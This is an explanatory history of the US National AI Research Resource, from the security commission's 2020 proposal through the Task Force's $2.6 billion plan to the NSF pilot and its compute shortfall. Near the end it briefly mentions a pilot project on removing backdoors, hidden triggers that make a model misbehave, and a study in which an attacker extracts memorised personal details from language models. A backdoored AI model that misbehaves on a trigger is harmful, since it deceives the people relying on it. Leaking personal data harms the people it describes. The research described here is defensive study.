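# The National AI Research Resource, from the NSCAI's proposal to the NSF pilot

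## The commission's proposal, 2020 to 2021

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives university researchers and students the computing power, data, software and training they need for work on artificial intelligence and often cannot afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most US academic computer science, has led it as a pilot since January 2024. The programme grew out of a worry among American academics, around 2019, that AI research was becoming too expensive for universities and that the most advanced work was moving to a few technology companies.

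Much of that expense is compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, which researchers buy, or rent from cloud companies. Large technology firms and elite universities have much more of it than other researchers do, a gap called the compute divide. Public compute is computing power that a government owns, pays for or arranges for researchers to use.

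The official proposal for the NAIRR came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body. According to the *Joint Written Testimony* that Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) gave to a House subcommittee, Congress created the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to consider how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several other members worked for companies that rent out computing power. Although its remit was national security, the commission proposed giving academics computing power because its members thought that America's lead in AI rested on its research, and that its universities, which do much of the basic research and train people in the field, were losing ground.

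Congress funds programmes in two steps. First it authorises a programme by passing a law that permits it and often names a sum. Then it appropriates the money in a separate spending law, often less than the authorised sum, so a programme can exist in law and have almost nothing to spend. In *AI innovation*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) note that the NSF and other science agencies have received much less than Congress authorised for them in 2022.

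### Who thought of it first

The commission's final report was due in March 2021, but the commissioners decided that AI was moving too fast for them to wait a year, so they published recommendations every quarter. They proposed the NAIRR in the first set, the NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), in March 2020. The defence authorisation act that became law on 1 January 2021 created a Task Force to plan the resource. In the final report, two months later, the commissioners asked Congress to fund the plan, which nobody had yet written.

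Stanford University seems to have had the idea before the commission. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), called for a "National Research Cloud" in late 2019. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* describes them as "one of the first" to do so. They made the case again on 28 March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), asking for a task force drawn from universities, government and industry. The commissioners cited that essay in a footnote to their memo as a similar proposal from 22 leading universities, led by Stanford. They cited it under the title *National Research Cloud*, but Stanford's website now uses the commission's term, the name that became standard.

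Sources disagree about whether and when the universities sent their joint letter. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) says they sent it to President Trump and Congress in 2019, and CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute* also says they submitted it. But Li and Etchemendy, who organised the letter and were in the best position to know, wrote in March 2020 that they had decided to hold it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. The letter may have been sent later, but it can hardly have been sent in 2019.

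### From a memo to a statute

On 4 June 2020, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. Representatives Eshoo, Gonzalez and Sherrill introduced the House version the same day. According to VentureBeat, more than 20 organisations had endorsed the idea by the end of June, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Congress then included the bill in the defence act.

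The senators' bill took much of its wording from draft legislation that the commission's staff had attached to the March memo. The draft defined the NAIRR as a "cloud-based system" that would give researchers and students in any branch of science access to compute, along with government and other data sets ready for AI use, educational tools and user support. The bill and the U.S. Code both repeat this definition nearly word for word, but without "cloud-based". They also include the draft's definition of "ownership" and much of its list of technical capabilities, including the phrase "resident data engineering and curation expertise".

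That is good evidence that the commission's draft and the bill share a text, but much weaker evidence about who influenced whom. Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* page says the institute worked throughout 2020 with the universities and with a group of lawmakers from both parties and both chambers. Stanford's people could have shaped the commission's draft before March, carried it to the senators afterwards, or persuaded the senators to want a bill at all, and the published texts would look the same in each case. The commissioners told the House in September that they supported the Task Force provision, and pointed to their March memo for the full recommendation. Both campaigns have a fair claim to credit, but nobody can divide it between them from the documents.

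The commissioners had asked for a study and a five-year pilot with funding. Congress kept only the study, and the section includes no sum of money. It told the NSF, working with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to set up a Task Force that would investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of such a resource and propose a roadmap. Congress also set a later deadline. The commission wanted a roadmap within 180 days of the law's passage, the senators' bill allowed nine months from the appointment of the Task Force's members, and the final law allowed eighteen.

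The law gave the Task Force twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, and made the heads of the NSF and OSTP (or their designees) its co-chairs. The Task Force had to settle who would own and govern the resource, what it should be able to do, how to give researchers access to government data, how to keep the resource secure and how to pay for it. Between the June bill and the final law, Congress also widened the review of privacy and civil liberties to include civil rights, and added civil and disability rights organisations to the groups the Task Force had to consult.

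### Twenty-five million dollars, then thirty

In March 2020 the commissioners proposed $25 million for the first year of the pilot and gave no figure for the other four years. A year later, *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the final report, proposed starting at $30 million a year. Companies would also contribute, and the budget would grow as the resource matured and gained users.

Otherwise the two versions are close. In both, researchers would get compute in the same place as government data, with staff to curate the data and help people use it. Both left the Task Force to choose between a single cloud and a federation of existing systems. The commissioners also ruled out a government-run data centre in both versions, because they judged that it would cost too much to start up. They preferred partnerships with companies and existing federal schemes. The 2021 text names two models: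 CloudBank, an NSF service that brokers commercial cloud access for researchers it funds, and a consortium that had opened supercomputers and other machines to COVID-19 research. A good part of the public money would therefore go to cloud companies, a consequence the commissioners did not discuss at length.

The sums were small even by 2020 standards. In the memo, the commissioners estimated that the compute needed to build a leading-edge model cost between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 a model, $25 million a year would pay for 250 models if all of it went on compute. But in their essay that same month, Li and Etchemendy reported that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. At that price, the budget would cover sixteen models. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 followed in 2020, and in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei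 on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li cited an analysis that put its computing cost at $5 million to $10 million. The final report's $30 million would have paid for three to six such training runs, with nothing left for staff, data or other projects.

The commission's estimate may have been fair for a typical academic project. As a description of the leading edge it was out of date on the day it appeared, and the commissioners raised their request by only a fifth while the price of a prominent model was rising several times over. Li and Etchemendy wanted a research cloud with $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the Task Force later arrived at $2.6 billion over six years. (The commission's number turned out to be the better forecast of what Congress would pay. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan put the NAIRR's funding at about $30 million a year as of fiscal year 2026.)

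### The other three parts

In the final report, the NAIRR was one of four parts of what the commissioners called a National AI Research Infrastructure. They had suggested earlier versions of two of the other parts, testbeds and data sets, in October 2020 in the NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020).

Testbeds are places to try AI systems on real problems. Examples include a range for self-driving vehicles, a house full of sensors, and a mock disaster site. Federal agencies would build or upgrade them, at a cost the commissioners did not specify, and open them to universities and companies. Some users would receive grants, and the rest would pay fees towards the upkeep.

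Open training data was the most developed of the three. AI systems learn from large collections of examples, and the commissioners complained that agencies were withholding data they could legally share with trusted researchers, because the agencies disliked the risk and did not trust their own security and privacy tools. The commission proposed teams of engineers to clean up public data and privacy researchers on loan to the agencies. It also asked for $25 million a year for five years at the Department of Energy, which it estimated would be enough to create and maintain five model data sets and add more as the programme matured.

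The fourth part was an open knowledge network, a very large public store of facts and the relations between them, in a form that software can use. The commissioners argued that only the biggest technology companies could afford to build such networks. They proposed that the NSF start by linking the specialised networks that agencies already had, again at $25 million a year for five years.

The three parts of the infrastructure that the commission priced total $80 million a year. In the same chapter, the commission proposed much larger sums for other purposes. It urged Congress to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal year 2026, and to create a new technology agency with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year.

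Congress had by then taken up some of the commission's proposals, mostly in general terms. The U.S. Code chapter that includes the Task Force, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), lists testbeds among the activities the government should support and allows federally funded AI institutes to spend their grants on them, but it does not create a national network of testbeds. It also gives the Department of Energy an AI research programme, with $200 million authorised for fiscal year 2021 and more in each later year. Standardised data sets are one of seven research topics the programme can fund, but the chapter does not include the dedicated data programme the commission proposed or any provision for an open knowledge network.

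The chapter provides slightly more support for compute than the Task Force section suggests. Congress told the NSF to ensure "adequate access" to research infrastructure for AI, and mentioned new computing resources and commercial cloud services as ways to do so. It authorised $868 million for the NSF's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising past $1 billion by 2024. In principle, the NSF could have started buying compute for academics straight away under this authorisation. But Congress still had to appropriate the money, and compute would have had to compete with all the research grants and fellowships the authorisation also covered.

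### Is compute really what researchers lack?

The proposal rests on the claim that universities are short of compute in particular. The commissioners argued that much current AI research needs expensive computation and large data sets, and that companies hold most of both. As a result, they said, academics outside the richest institutions cannot attempt certain kinds of work or teach it properly, and the country's research tilts towards whatever companies find profitable. They conceded in 2021 that cloud services had made basic tools far easier to get, but their concern was cutting-edge work.

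The firmest evidence of scarcity in the commission's March 2020 memo concerns ordinary grant money. In 2018 the NSF spent $165 million on core AI research and turned away another $185 million in proposals that its reviewers had rated highly. Over five years, federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 per cent while tenure-track jobs in the field grew by 118 per cent. One of the memo's seven opening principles is that talent "remains the most important driver of progress in all facets of AI". The memo's only evidence on compute is a cost estimate that was too low. A sceptic could accept every figure in the memo and conclude that Congress should fund more grants and let researchers decide whether to spend them on chips.

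By the final report, the commissioners had better support. They took the term "compute divide" from Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Ahmed and Wahed compared who published before and after 2012, when deep learning, the method behind most current AI, which needs a lot of computing power, took off unexpectedly. Large firms and the world's top 50 universities gained ground at the major AI conferences, while universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground. To check that this was more than a general trend, they estimated statistically how those conferences would have developed without deep learning, and the gap remained.

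The argument is weakest at its last step, from "deep learning did this" to "compute did this". A list of conference papers doesn't show how many chips each team had, so Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of compute from the topics that the different groups wrote about. Firms and elite universities also had more data, higher salaries and better-connected students, all of which became more valuable at the same time. The commissioners also cited Joel Klinger and colleagues' *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), which analysed preprints and found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and leaned towards computationally intensive methods. This supports the worry about tilt, but it doesn't show that professors with more chips would choose different topics from companies with more chips, and they might choose similar ones.

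More direct evidence comes from asking academics what they have. According to a Stanford report quoted by deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, academics with any access to compute typically have between one and eight AI chips, while industry researchers may have thousands. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers about their hardware and measured what such hardware can do. One of their test cases was Pythia-1B, a small language model originally trained on 64 chips in three days. They found that an academic could reproduce it on four chips in 18 days with careful settings. The shortage is therefore real but less limiting than academics tend to assume, at least for small models. Still, 18 days is a long time to wait to find out that an experiment failed, and a model of that size was already far behind the commercial ones.

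The strongest evidence against the premise is *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Micah Musser and colleagues asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies what held their work back, and talent ranked above compute. Most respondents did not regard compute as their main constraint, and the people most worried about running short of it in future were those who already used the most.

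This evidence should weaken the belief that compute is the universal bottleneck, though perhaps not overturn it. People choose projects that fit their equipment, so a researcher who gave up on training large models in 2019 and moved to a question that needed less compute may sincerely report in a survey that compute is no obstacle. The survey also came out in spring 2023, when the boom that followed ChatGPT had barely begun, and a good deal of academic AI research has since turned to the kind of model that needs the most compute.

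Newer work on that kind of model gives a mixed answer. Yuexing Hao and colleagues, in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), reviewed some 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, and surveyed 229 of the first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to attract more citations. But the amount of compute did not line up strongly with whether the authors worked in a university or a company, which is not what a simple story of rich firms and poor professors would predict. (Strong groups attract both chips and citations, so the first finding doesn't establish that the chips caused the citations. And authors who never managed to publish for lack of compute are missing from the sample.)

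These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different researchers. A lack of compute clearly constrains those who want to build models near the frontier or examine how they work, but for the typical academic it is one of several shortages, and often not the worst. The commission justified the NAIRR by the widening gap at the cutting edge, but requested a budget that could only have helped typical academics.

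## The Task Force's plan, 2021 to 2023

The Task Force that Congress had ordered started work in June 2021. Its twelve members included Fei-Fei Li; Dan Stanzione, who ran a large university supercomputing centre in Texas; and Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business and had also sat on the commission. The Task Force therefore had members from both kinds of organisation that might supply the compute, university centres and cloud companies. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who later co-wrote the Atlantic Council's brief, became the OSTP co-chair in August 2022.

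The members held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 outside experts and twice asked the public for comments, receiving 84 responses in 2021 and 24 in 2022. They also scheduled a two-hour listening session, which ended after 55 minutes because only eight people spoke. The Task Force published an interim report in May 2022 and its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

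### One portal, many owners

The Task Force chose a federation of existing systems over a single cloud, the other design the commission had left open. A majority of members picked the NSF as its administrative home because the agency already funded shared computing and knew researchers in every branch of science. Eight to ten federal staff there would manage the programme, and a steering committee of senior officials from the agencies with a large stake in AI research would decide its direction. The members modelled this arrangement on how the US government runs synchrotrons and other big scientific facilities. They worried that an agency in sole charge would look after its own mission and neglect the researchers whom other agencies fund.

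An independent organisation outside government, the "Operating Entity", would manage the resource day to day. It could be a new body or a consortium of universities, laboratories and companies. It would build the portal, write the rules, help users and bring in new technology. Boards on science, technology and ethics would advise it, as would a committee of users. Universities, national laboratories and companies would run most of the computers themselves and supply computing time as resource providers, paid by individual agencies. A researcher would log in once, find compute, data and software in one catalogue, and submit her job without seeing these arrangements.

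In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force had also proposed a board of governors. The members later dropped it because the operator might have received conflicting orders from the board and the steering committee. Their plan still had a more serious weakness, which was that Congress would have to fund the operator through the NSF and then fund the machines through several agencies. Congress could easily end up paying for a portal that gave access to few machines.

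### Getting time on the machines

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies. Small companies could join if they had won federal research grants. Stanford HAI (2022) had advised against admitting even these companies, because somebody would have to decide which private research was in the public interest. It suggested that other agencies offer small firms subsidised loans instead. The Task Force's rule avoids some of that difficulty by relying on a grant decision an agency has already made. Larger companies could get limited access for work in the public interest.

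Researchers could get an allocation in two ways. In the first, each participating agency would receive a quota of credits and distribute them as it chose, for instance along with its research grants. The quota would depend on factors such as how much AI research the agency supported and what it had contributed to the NAIRR.

The second route was to apply to the operator, which would review larger requests more closely. An applicant who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class of students for a term, would fill in a simple form and hear back from staff within two weeks. Panels of expert reviewers would meet every quarter to consider larger projects, and could grant, reduce or refuse each request. Users who needed still more computing could buy it if there was spare capacity. This route mattered most for the stated aim of widening access, because a newcomer without a federal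 grant could use it.

The NAIRR Task Force divided the resource into NAIRR-Open, for ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure, for sensitive data such as health records and confidential government statistics. NAIRR-Secure would follow the "Five Safes", a framework under which the data's custodians check the project, the people, the setting, the data and anything that leaves the system. Agencies would keep their existing approval procedures, so a researcher with a NAIRR allocation would still have to apply for restricted data.

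The Task Force left the operator and its ethics board to write the ethical criteria for judging research proposals and the resources on offer, so nobody could tell from the plan which projects the NAIRR would turn away. Every user would take annual training in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The operator would quarantine data sets with legal or discriminatory problems, but keep an archive of retired ones so that researchers could study their biases. It would also publish a register of projects, with their methods and the data they used.

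The timetable had four phases. In the first year, Congress would provide money and the government would choose an operator. The operator would then hire staff, write policies and sign up the first providers. Initial service would begin nine months after the operator's appointment, and no later than 21 months after the government launched the programme. The resource would be in full operation by the fourth year. This was quick for a system with a new operator and several funding agencies, and it depended on Congress acting at once. As a precaution, the members suggested a pilot on existing machines in the meantime, which the NSF took up a year later.

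### Where the $2.6 billion came from

Most of the budget was for resource providers. The Task Force wanted $750 million of new resources every two years, each set lasting six years, so that a third of the system would always be fairly new. Three rounds come to $2.25 billion over six years. The operator would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, plus some extra for setup in the first year, and outside evaluation would cost another $5 million a year. The Task Force gave the total as about $2.6 billion, though its detailed figures add up to $2.65 billion. It also drafted a bill to authorise $440 million a year.

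The members expected about 45 per cent of a typical award from the $750 million to go on buying equipment and 55 per cent on running it for six years. The provider money also had to cover data, software and training.

The Task Force's $2.6 billion budget averages about $433 million a year, roughly 14 times the $30 million that the commission had proposed two years earlier. The operator alone would have cost twice that $30 million. But the commission's figure was only a starting amount, while the Task Force's covered a finished national service, paid for mainly by the government, including staff, data and replacement machines. The commission had also budgeted separately for data sets and a knowledge network. If those are counted, the Task Force's yearly average is a little over five times the commission's.

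Most of the remaining gap comes from the method. The NAIRR Task Force started from a count of supercomputer users, while the commission didn't publish a count of users. The Task Force took what one agency had spent on advanced computing from fiscal year 2016 through 2021, adjusted for researchers having requested more computing time than was available, and calculated that meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion. About 19,000 people used those machines, so the cost came to roughly $53,000 per user over the six years. The members then assumed that every federally funded AI researcher in the groups they wanted to serve would use the NAIRR, that each would need about as much computing as a typical supercomputer user, and that the field would keep growing fast.

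This is a reasonable way to start, but the members published no calculation for the step from $1 billion to $2.25 billion. At $53,000 each, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. Yet the members expected the full system to offer 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a machine with four AI chips. Newer chips do more for the money, which may explain part of the difference, but the members said their budget did not account for falling chip prices.

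The number of likely users was also very uncertain. An analysis for the Task Force found that about 405,000 researchers at American institutions had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but fewer than 15,000 had published five or more. Serving these two groups would require very different budgets.

Unlike the commission's budget, the plan provided for work near the frontier. The Task Force asked for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It calculated that if half of the full system went to ordinary users, the other half could support up to 120 projects a year on the scale of GPT-3. That would have been a major change for universities. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, while the plan came out in 2023 and its first machines would have been ready in late 2024 at the earliest.

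### Would the cloud companies gain most?

Most of this money would go to whoever supplied the machines, and critics expected that to be the cloud companies. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the Task Force to recommend against a shared resource. They argued that only a few companies had enough compute and that these companies also supplied the tools researchers use to build AI, so the NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from them for years. They said this would strengthen the companies' hold on AI research, which the programme was meant to loosen, and make them harder to regulate.

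As evidence, the critics pointed to the commission's preference for partnerships with companies and to statements by other supporters. Etchemendy had told the magazine *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake", because it would be obsolete within a few years. They also called the commission "a very conflicted body", because executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it alongside Schmidt.

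Those ties cannot explain the whole proposal, since Stanford made it too and has no cloud business. But Stanford HAI disclosed in its October 2021 white paper that it received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the university had lobbied for the law that created the Task Force. These interests are a good reason to check the advice, but they don't establish whether renting was the wrong choice.

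The critics wanted the money to go to scholarships for under-represented students and to research on AI's effects on society. They complained that a plan centred on compute treated law, history and anthropology as marginal to the study of AI, and that large models reproduce bias and use a lot of energy. They also asked for a pause until the government had worked out how to protect people's data.

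Their claim that there was no alternative to the big companies was overstated. The Department of Energy already owned Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 AI chips, and the NSF had paid for university machines for years. Their point about tools is stronger. As the NAIRR Task Force acknowledged, companies developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two software packages on which much AI research depends. Both are free for anyone to use and change, which limits the companies' control, but a researcher on a public machine would still be using software the companies developed.

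Representatives of Google and IBM answered critics in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, saying that no company would have a monopoly if the NAIRR used several cloud providers. Using several providers would help the government bargain, but it would not address the critics' complaint about a handful of companies, because the money would still go to those companies.

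Other supporters shared the critics' worry but drew the opposite conclusion. *Do We Really Want Facebook and Amazon to Rule AI?*, a 2021 opinion essay in The Hill, presented a national research cloud as a way to support basic, non-commercial research. Some saw renting as a practical choice. Cary advised giving researchers compute through CloudBank, the NSF's existing broker, in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a comment from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, also submitted comments.

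### Renting against building

The most useful contribution was Stanford HAI's white paper, which compared the cost of building a supercomputer with that of renting cloud computing. It estimated that the Summit supercomputer had cost about $192 million to build and maintain for five years. It priced an equal number of the same chips on Amazon's cloud, with the 10 per cent discount that one major university had negotiated. If the chips ran constantly, Amazon's cloud would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit. If demand rose and fell sharply each day, so that the customer could save money by renting less in quiet hours, it would still cost 2.8 times as much. To match Summit's cost under constant use, the government would have needed a discount of 88 per cent.

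Earlier studies also found the cloud more expensive. Purdue University found that Amazon's cloud would cost 2.73 times as much as the university's own cluster, and Google's 5.54 times as much. Canada's national computing service put the cloud at four to ten times the cost of its own machines. Stanford's finding is also easier to trust because it ran against the interests of its institute's donors.

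But the gap is probably smaller than 7.5 times. The researchers included only about $15 million for five years of maintenance, and they warned that they might have missed other running costs. The Task Force later assumed that running a machine costs up to a fifth of its purchase price every year. At that rate, Summit's five-year cost rises to about $330 million, and Amazon would cost a little over four times as much under constant use and 1.6 times as much under fluctuating use. Public machines are still cheaper if they are kept busy, and they probably would be, because researchers were already asking for more time than the existing centres had.

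Renting has advantages that a cost ratio leaves out. A new public machine takes about two years to build after a contractor is chosen, while a cloud account works immediately. Cloud companies keep adding new chips, and many AI researchers already know their software. The white paper therefore recommended renting at first, through an expanded CloudBank, and also building a public machine as a trial to see whether it could replace the cloud later. It answered the worry about entrenching companies by arguing that the government would have to buy from a concentrated industry either way, since a few firms make the chips and build the supercomputers. That is true, but buying a machine once leaves the government less dependent on its supplier than paying rent every month.

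### The mix the Task Force chose

Early signs suggested that the Task Force would favour renting computing power from companies. The only outside presentation at its first meeting was about a health research programme that buys computing time from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021), members wanted to learn from the programme about public-private partnerships. By the interim report, they had settled on a mix of public and commercial machines, which they kept in the final plan.

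Cloud companies could compete to become resource providers, and the operator would negotiate discounted contracts with one or more of them. The NAIRR Task Force also wanted to expand existing public computing centres and pay for new machines. No award could exceed $200 million, and each round would have at least six winners. Every provider's system would run a standard software package so that researchers could move their work between providers more easily.

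The members set no limit on the cloud companies' total share. They left the balance to the competitions, in which cost would be one of the criteria. A rough sum suggests that public machines would have had to do most of the work. At full strength, the system was supposed to supply 140 million to 180 million hours a year on four-chip machines, from a provider budget of $375 million a year. At the Amazon price in Stanford's comparison, about $4.80 an hour for four chips, those hours would cost $670 million to $860 million. On machines like Summit they would cost less than $200 million, even with the higher running costs. (Both prices are for an older chip, so this is only a guide.)

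The plan therefore answers much of the charge that the NAIRR would be a subsidy for cloud companies, as long as the agencies tracked the costs. It does much less to reduce dependence on the industry in general. Chip makers would profit from every machine, public or private, and companies could also donate computing or tools in return for access to the NAIRR or help with recruiting. The Task Force did hear from its critics. The founder of Data & Society spoke at its meeting on civil rights, and members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. These critics may have influenced the ethics board and the rules on data, but the members never seriously considered the proposal to spend the money on something other than computing infrastructure. Congress had asked them for a plan to build a research resource, and they could have rejected the resource only by finding it unfeasible or inadvisable.

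## The pilot and the Operations Center, 2024 to 2026

Nine months after the Task Force published its plan, Congress had provided none of the $2.6 billion. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the NSF 90 days to launch a pilot in line with the Task Force's recommendations. The order provided no new money, so when the NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, it relied on machines the government had already paid for and on donations from companies.

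The machines included university supercomputers such as Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The Department of Energy added time on Summit, the supercomputer in Stanford's cost comparison. Researchers in other sciences were already using these systems, so the pilot got only a share of the time. The NSF also paid $5.3 million to add 136 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, as Bruch (2024) reported for the Center. The money also covered storage and two years of operation.

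The largest donors on the NSF's list of partners were Nvidia, which pledged $30 million, mostly in computing on its own cloud, and Microsoft, which pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. The pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, compared with the $375 million a year that the Task Force had wanted for resource providers. The pledges probably cost the donors less than their stated value, since a cloud company can supply computing for less than it charges.

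President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The pilot continued because the NSF was running it under its ordinary powers and the companies had volunteered. The new administration also favoured the idea, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a lasting organisation to run the NAIRR. Two months later, the NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), cited that plan.

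### From proposal to machine time

The pilot admits the groups the Task Force had named, from universities to small companies with federal grants, as long as the applicant works in the United States. Most machines are open to non-citizens. Every project must involve AI, and applicants need their own research funding. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot supplies infrastructure but does not fund research. Free computing is of limited use to a professor who cannot pay a student to work with it, so the funding requirement probably excludes some of the people the NAIRR was supposed to reach.

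*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes what researchers can request. The pilot mainly offers time on supercomputers with GPUs, the most common AI chips. It also offers cloud credits, access to experimental chips, software licences, and credits for using models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers can request GPU time and online notebooks in which students write and run code.

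A full research request is three pages long and can be submitted at any time. At least two reviewers read it, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, whether the method is sound, whether the team is ready to start and whether the calculations behind the request are correct. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce the amount requested. Applicants get a decision within three months. Those who succeed wait another one to three weeks for an account, have up to a year to use their allocation and must share their results openly.

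Reviewers also look for evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale before, which favours people who already had access to large machines. To address this, the NSF introduced a start-up allocation in 2025 that gives newcomers up to three months on one system to run the tests that a full request needs. Applicants fill in a short form, and the review takes two weeks.

Allocations vary widely in size. Michael and Middelkoop, who teach applicants how to write requests, cite two requests as excellent. One asked for 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one GPU) and 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip, while the other asked for $16,000 of OpenAI credits for a public data service. Their sample course, with 150 students, needs 3,000 GPU-hours. At the larger end, a team building chemistry models called MIST received a 40-GPU cluster through the NAIRR, according to NVIDIA, and used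 another 200,000 GPU-hours on a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

### From safety to science

Stanford Research Computing told its users that the first open call was only for research on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The call offered only a few federal machines. Antypas (2024), the head of the NSF office in charge, described transparent and responsible AI as a key focus in the talk *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*.

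The NSF later opened the pilot to a much wider range of research. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* advertised a call whose priorities included scientific discovery, simulations and open-source models for specific uses. By September 2025 the NSF had updated the list again, and it had six areas. The first included both scientific discovery and "interpretability, security and trust", which was the closest topic on the list to safety.

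The change of president doesn't explain all of this. At the pilot's first annual meeting, in February 2025, researchers were already presenting work on cancer reports and medical records, which they must have begun while Biden's order was in force. Safety research also continued. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) highlighted a project on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), along with others on farming and wildfires. But the first call was only for safety research, and safety researchers now compete with applicants from every other science.

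### A project on memorisation

Large language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word, including copyrighted passages and personal details. Outsiders can rarely work out why a commercial model memorised one text and not another, because companies seldom disclose their training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training 21 models themselves. The pilot made the project possible, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* (2026).

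The researchers trained the main models in pairs on the same large body of English text, but for one model in each pair they added extra material, such as book passages, made-up biographies and questions from standard AI tests. They chose at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times, so if the model memorized the frequent items better, repetition had to be the cause. The added material made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total text.

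Models trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorised a text repeated a given number of times less well than models trained on 100 billion. Models forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they retained material that appeared only in the last quarter better than material spread over the whole run. Larger models memorised after fewer repetitions. When a biography had appeared just 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of the facts about the person could get one of the larger models to reveal the missing one almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to place sensitive data early in training and dilute it with more text. It is less certain that this advice holds at commercial scale, since a model like Meta's Llama 3 is trained on 30 times as much text as their largest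 runs.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. That puts the 21 models at about 7.7 × 10²² operations, or roughly 170,000 hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip common in universities, running at 40 per cent of its top speed. A laboratory with eight A100s, the upper end of what academics typically have, would need well over two years. But the finding about timing came from six small models, which the same laboratory could have trained in about six weeks. The pilot mainly contributed the larger models and the evidence that size makes memorisation worse.

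### How much compute, and for how many?

In 2024 CSET, the Georgetown centre whose survey had ranked talent above compute, estimated that the pilot's machines had a combined capacity of about 5,000 H100s, most of it used for other work. By comparison, Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. By that summer, the pilot had allocated projects about 3.3 million hours of computing time, some counted per GPU and some per server. That was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

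In late 2024 the Department of Energy retired Summit, which accounted for 87.5 per cent of the capacity in CSET's estimate. The remaining machines had the computing capacity of only about 600 H100s. The NSF has since added better machines. By September 2025 the available federally funded systems had about 1,360 H100-generation chips, many of which other scientists also use.

Demand was much larger. OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software to the pilot, reported in its post *One Year In* that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the first annual meeting. The federal machines in Michael and Middelkoop's list have about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs, old and new. If those ran nonstop for a year and served only the pilot, they would supply about 30 million GPU-hours.

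That comparison exaggerates the shortage somewhat. Computing was free to applicants and requests had no upper limit, so people had every reason to ask for plenty. Projects on Summit also had to be big enough to need at least a fifth of the machine, which is over 900,000 GPU-hours in a single week, and a few dozen such requests could account for a good part of the total. Still, the true demand would have to be a small fraction of what researchers requested for the supply to have met it. (OpenMined describes the 100 million hours as evidence of "massive unmet need" and, further down, as a sign that the compute is available. Only the first reading makes sense.)

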